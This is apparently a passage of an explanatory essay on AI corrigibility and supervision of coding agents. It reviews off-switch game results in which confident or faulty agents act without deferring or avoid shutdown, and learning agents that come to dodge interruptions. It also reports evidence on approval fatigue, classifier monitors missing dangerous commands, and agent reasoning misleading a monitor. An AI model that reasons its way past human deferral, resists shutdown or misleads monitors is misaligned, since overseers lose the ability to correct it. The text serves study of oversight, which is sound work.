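At e = 0.1, deferring is worth 5, so the agent should still ask. At e = 0.4, deferring is worth 2, the same as acting. Above e = 0.4, the agent does better by deleting the files without asking.

The threshold of 0.4 is also the agent's own chance of being wrong. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, the rule is the same as for a classifier that defers to an expert. An agent that is 99% sure will therefore ask only someone it expects to be right more than 99% of the time. This is sometimes sensible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

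The result is worrying for very capable agents, though, because an agent has less reason to defer to the people around it as it becomes more accurate than they are. An agent that only overestimates its own accuracy behaves the same way. Designers can't solve this by making the agent doubt everything, because it would then achieve less. In the paper's simulations, this loss was greater when the agent had more actions to choose from.

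The game also makes the person the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that if there were other sources, the robot might disable its switch, consult them and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the lack of other sources among the conditions for the result, along with the agent's uncertainty being well calibrated and the person's decisions being rational enough to be informative.

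### Agents that are wrong about human wishes

Carey examined the effect of a programming error in the robot's model of human values. In Carey's game, the robot can take a safe action worth 1 point to the person, or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 points or −50. The person knows the risky action's actual value and can give orders. But one robot in ten has a plus sign in place of a minus sign, so it calculates the value of the harmful case as +54.

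The faulty robot rates the risky action as good in both cases, so an order to stop cannot change its decision. In one game out of 20, a faulty robot meets the harmful case and loses 50 points, which lowers the average score by 2.5 points per game. No game can yield more than 2 points, so the person loses on average whatever orders they give.

If programmers hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown order, the person can first ask for the safe action, then order a shutdown if the robot ignores the request. This yields 1 point from nine robots out of ten and nothing from the tenth, an average of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can reach the same goal while avoiding the place where the shutdown order works, it does so, and the average is negative again.

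Carey argues that the stop button should rely on as little of the system as possible, because people need it most when something else has gone wrong. Ideally, a small shutdown module would have code that engineers can verify and would work even if the agent's goals and beliefs are wrong. This resembles the simple backup controllers that some engineers pair with complex software, but the agent must also have no incentive to remove the module.

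Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, finds that an agent may refuse to defer even without a programming error. In one example, an AI assistant called Rob must decide whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. Asking first raises this only to 40.5, by avoiding the one case in ten where she would dislike the hotel. Rob therefore does better by booking without asking if there is more than about a 1.2% chance that Alice's answer is misleading, either because Rob misheard or because she doesn't know what she wants.

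Rob might also ask Alice and then ignore her answer. If her answer has a 2% chance of being misleading, Rob would be about 84% sure after a "no" that she dislikes the hotel. But she would lose only 5 points on average if she dislikes it and gain 45 if she likes it, so booking it would still gain her almost 3 points on average.

If Rob's beliefs about Alice are accurate, this may even be the right decision. But the off-switch game was attractive because designers would not have to specify human preferences correctly in advance. Neth points out that they would instead have to give the agent the right starting beliefs about those preferences, which is presumably just as hard.

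Neth also questions whether every agent would choose to learn what people prefer. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes can prefer to avoid evidence because it might be misleading. This is a problem because many people would want a powerful agent to be cautious in this way.

All these results concern idealized agents that maximize expected utility, and Neth acknowledges that nothing in the design of current language models obviously works this way. Designers can use the results to identify which incentives they should look for, but not to predict how a particular model will behave. Training might also make a model deferential without it calculating expected utility. *The Veto Variable* describes a suggestion by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that corrigibility could become a stable disposition if developers reward deference and penalize attempts to avoid shutdown.

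### Learning to avoid interruptions

An agent that learns by trial and error can come to avoid interruptions without reasoning about them. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for bringing in a box from outside, the more important job. It rains half the time, and whenever it rains on the robot, a person shuts it down and carries it inside. Going out earns only 0.5 points on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors. The person wanted to keep the robot dry but accidentally taught it to neglect its more important job. A robot that could block the shutdown signal might learn to do that instead.

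Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions don't change what it eventually learns to do. It should come to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. They show that some standard learning methods already have this property and others do not. Two common methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both estimate how good an action is by adding its immediate reward r to the discounted value of what comes next:

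Q-learning: r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next situation, a′ is an action in that situation, Q is its estimated value, and γ is a discount for later rewards. Q-learning uses the best action available next, whatever the robot does. Sarsa uses the action the robot takes, even if a person forces it. If a person shuts the robot down in the rain, Sarsa therefore lowers its estimate of going outside, while Q-learning does not. A small change makes Sarsa safe too. After an interruption, it uses an action the robot would have chosen for itself.

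The proofs make the strong assumption that the designers gave the robot a correct reward function, so they don't cover an agent with the wrong goal. They also require the robot to keep exploring, which means the button cannot work every time at first. The probability that pressing it interrupts the robot approaches 100% only as the robot continues to learn. An unreliable button might be acceptable while a robot learns to sort boxes, but not while one is operating near a cliff.

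Orseau and Armstrong were also unsure whether their approach would work for policy search, which adjusts an agent's behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action. Developers commonly train language models with such methods. Planned shutdowns are a separate problem. A robot that acts as if nobody will interrupt it won't put down a heavy box just before its nightly 2 a.m. shutdown.

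*Interruptibility* (Yudkowsky, 2017) describes interruptibility as only one part of corrigibility. An agent can be safely interruptible and still deceive its programmers or fail to repair a broken stop button.

### How people supervise coding agents

Even an agent that would stop when told needs someone to tell it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models. Many involved Claude Code, an agent that writes software and runs commands on a user's computer. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings.

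Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and this rose to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks something or has to stop. With experience, many people move from approving each action (being "in the loop") to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed (being "on the loop").

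The extra interruptions by experienced users suggest that they were actively monitoring the agent, as Anthropic says, although they may also have been attempting harder tasks. But the most common reason for interrupting, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and in another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Someone who notices that an agent is on the wrong track may still miss a dangerous command.

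Claude Code also stopped on its own to ask for clarification, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. These questions are useful, but an agent asks only about what it recognizes as uncertain.

The study covers late 2025 and early 2026, and Claude Code has since moved further away from having users approve each action. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that a classifier would check each action instead of the user for most subscribers. Users had been approving 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove they were careless, since most of the requests were probably harmless. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve. Some users had turned off the prompts altogether.

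A direct test supports this explanation. The software vendor Hyrax reports that human testers caught 13.6% of 1,053 dangerous commands, while Anthropic's classifier caught 89%. People blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Such an action may leave no trace in the finished code, even if it deleted data or exposed a password. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. The sample wasn't representative, and the survey can't show whether knowing about the problems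 made any difference. Still, warning people about risks isn't enough to ensure that they check an agent's actions closely.

People seem to supervise an agent better when they review its plan than when they review its individual requests. Hyrax reports that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed and about 3% of its individual requests. Some of those rejections were surely about taste rather than danger. But a plan arrives before the work begins and explains what the agent is trying to do, whereas a single command may make sense only to someone who has followed the previous 50.

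*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites interviews with developers that identified four forms of supervision: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the result. Approval prompts are a poor substitute for these, but some people still keep them for work that affects others. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer called Kai describes running three or four sessions at once without approving each action. When the agent reviews a colleague's code for him, though, he goes back to checking each review himself.

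### Actions that nobody can undo

A person who watches an agent and intervenes can prevent only the damage it has not yet done. If the agent deletes the only copy of a database or emails a confidential file to the wrong customer, stopping it a second later is too late. Someone or something has to intervene before such actions happen.

Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions its models took through its programming interface were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions in a session would take about four irreversible ones. Asking the user to approve those four would be far less tiring than asking about all 500, and the user might read the requests. But irreversible actions are hard to identify. Deleting a file is reversible if there is a backup, and an agent that wrongly believes there is one will not ask. The rate also varies widely between agents. For example,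 an agent that answers customers' emails takes an irreversible action every time it sends a reply.

Engineers can make more of an agent's actions reversible. An email system can hold messages for ten minutes before sending them, and a database can keep deleted records for a month. Engineers can also withhold permissions, so that an agent can prepare a payment but not make it. Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade developers to give agents more freedom, and in more than half of the answers, respondents wanted agents to be bounded, observable or reversible. These safeguards don't depend on what the agent is trying to do, provided that it can't change them.

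In the most serious examples, the harm can't be undone. Neth borrows one from Russell, in which an AI has a plan to stop climate change that will also turn the sky permanently orange. If the AI is confident enough in the plan and slightly doubts that people's answers reflect what they want, it may calculate that going ahead without asking is better.

Shutdown can also do irreversible harm. In the off-switch game, shutdown is always worth 0, but if someone stops an agent halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new system and deleting the old ones as it goes, neither system may be usable. Soares and colleagues acknowledge that defining a safe shutdown is a separate, hard problem. The agent needs an equivalent of a car's minimal risk condition, such as finishing the current record and leaving both systems readable.

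### Work that nobody can follow

Agents increasingly do more work than one person can check. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. Suppose an agent writes 20,000 lines of code overnight and a careful reviewer can read 400 lines an hour. The review would take 50 hours, and the agent could work several more nights in that time.

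Anthropic found that a person was involved in some way in 87% of the actions its models took on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. People were therefore involved less often in the work that is hardest to check. Software is still easier to check than some other work, because developers can run it and see whether it works. Checking a legal argument or a diagnosis may take as much expertise as producing it.

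Some people conclude that supervision will matter more as agents become more capable. A more capable agent with the wrong goals can do more harm, and developers can't yet verify an agent's values. They can only observe its behaviour, which may change outside tests, as it did when Anthropic's models reached the real internet during security exercises. Nayebi (2026) presents corrigibility as a more neutral aim than specifying all human values. People who disagree about which goals an AI should have may still agree that someone must be able to correct it.

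Others expect unaided human supervision to matter less, because people will not understand enough of the work to correct it. Automation bias makes this worse. They think other software will have to do most of the checking, and that a person who insists on approving every step will mainly slow the work down. Anthropic argues against laws requiring human approval of every action. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but its users' habits support it.

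A classifier that catches 89% of dangerous commands is a much better safeguard for individual commands than a person who catches 13.6%. But the classifier still missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and those may include the ones a hostile or badly mistaken agent would choose. An agent's written reasoning can also mislead an AI monitor, as it did when Anthropic re-examined one of its security incidents. People still have to measure how often the classifier fails, decide what it should block, and take over when it isn't adequate. Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

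The two views are compatible because the need to correct agents can grow even as people become less able to notice on their own when correction is necessary. A manager can cut off an agent's access without understanding 20,000 lines of code, but needs a reason to do it, and that reason will increasingly come from another machine.
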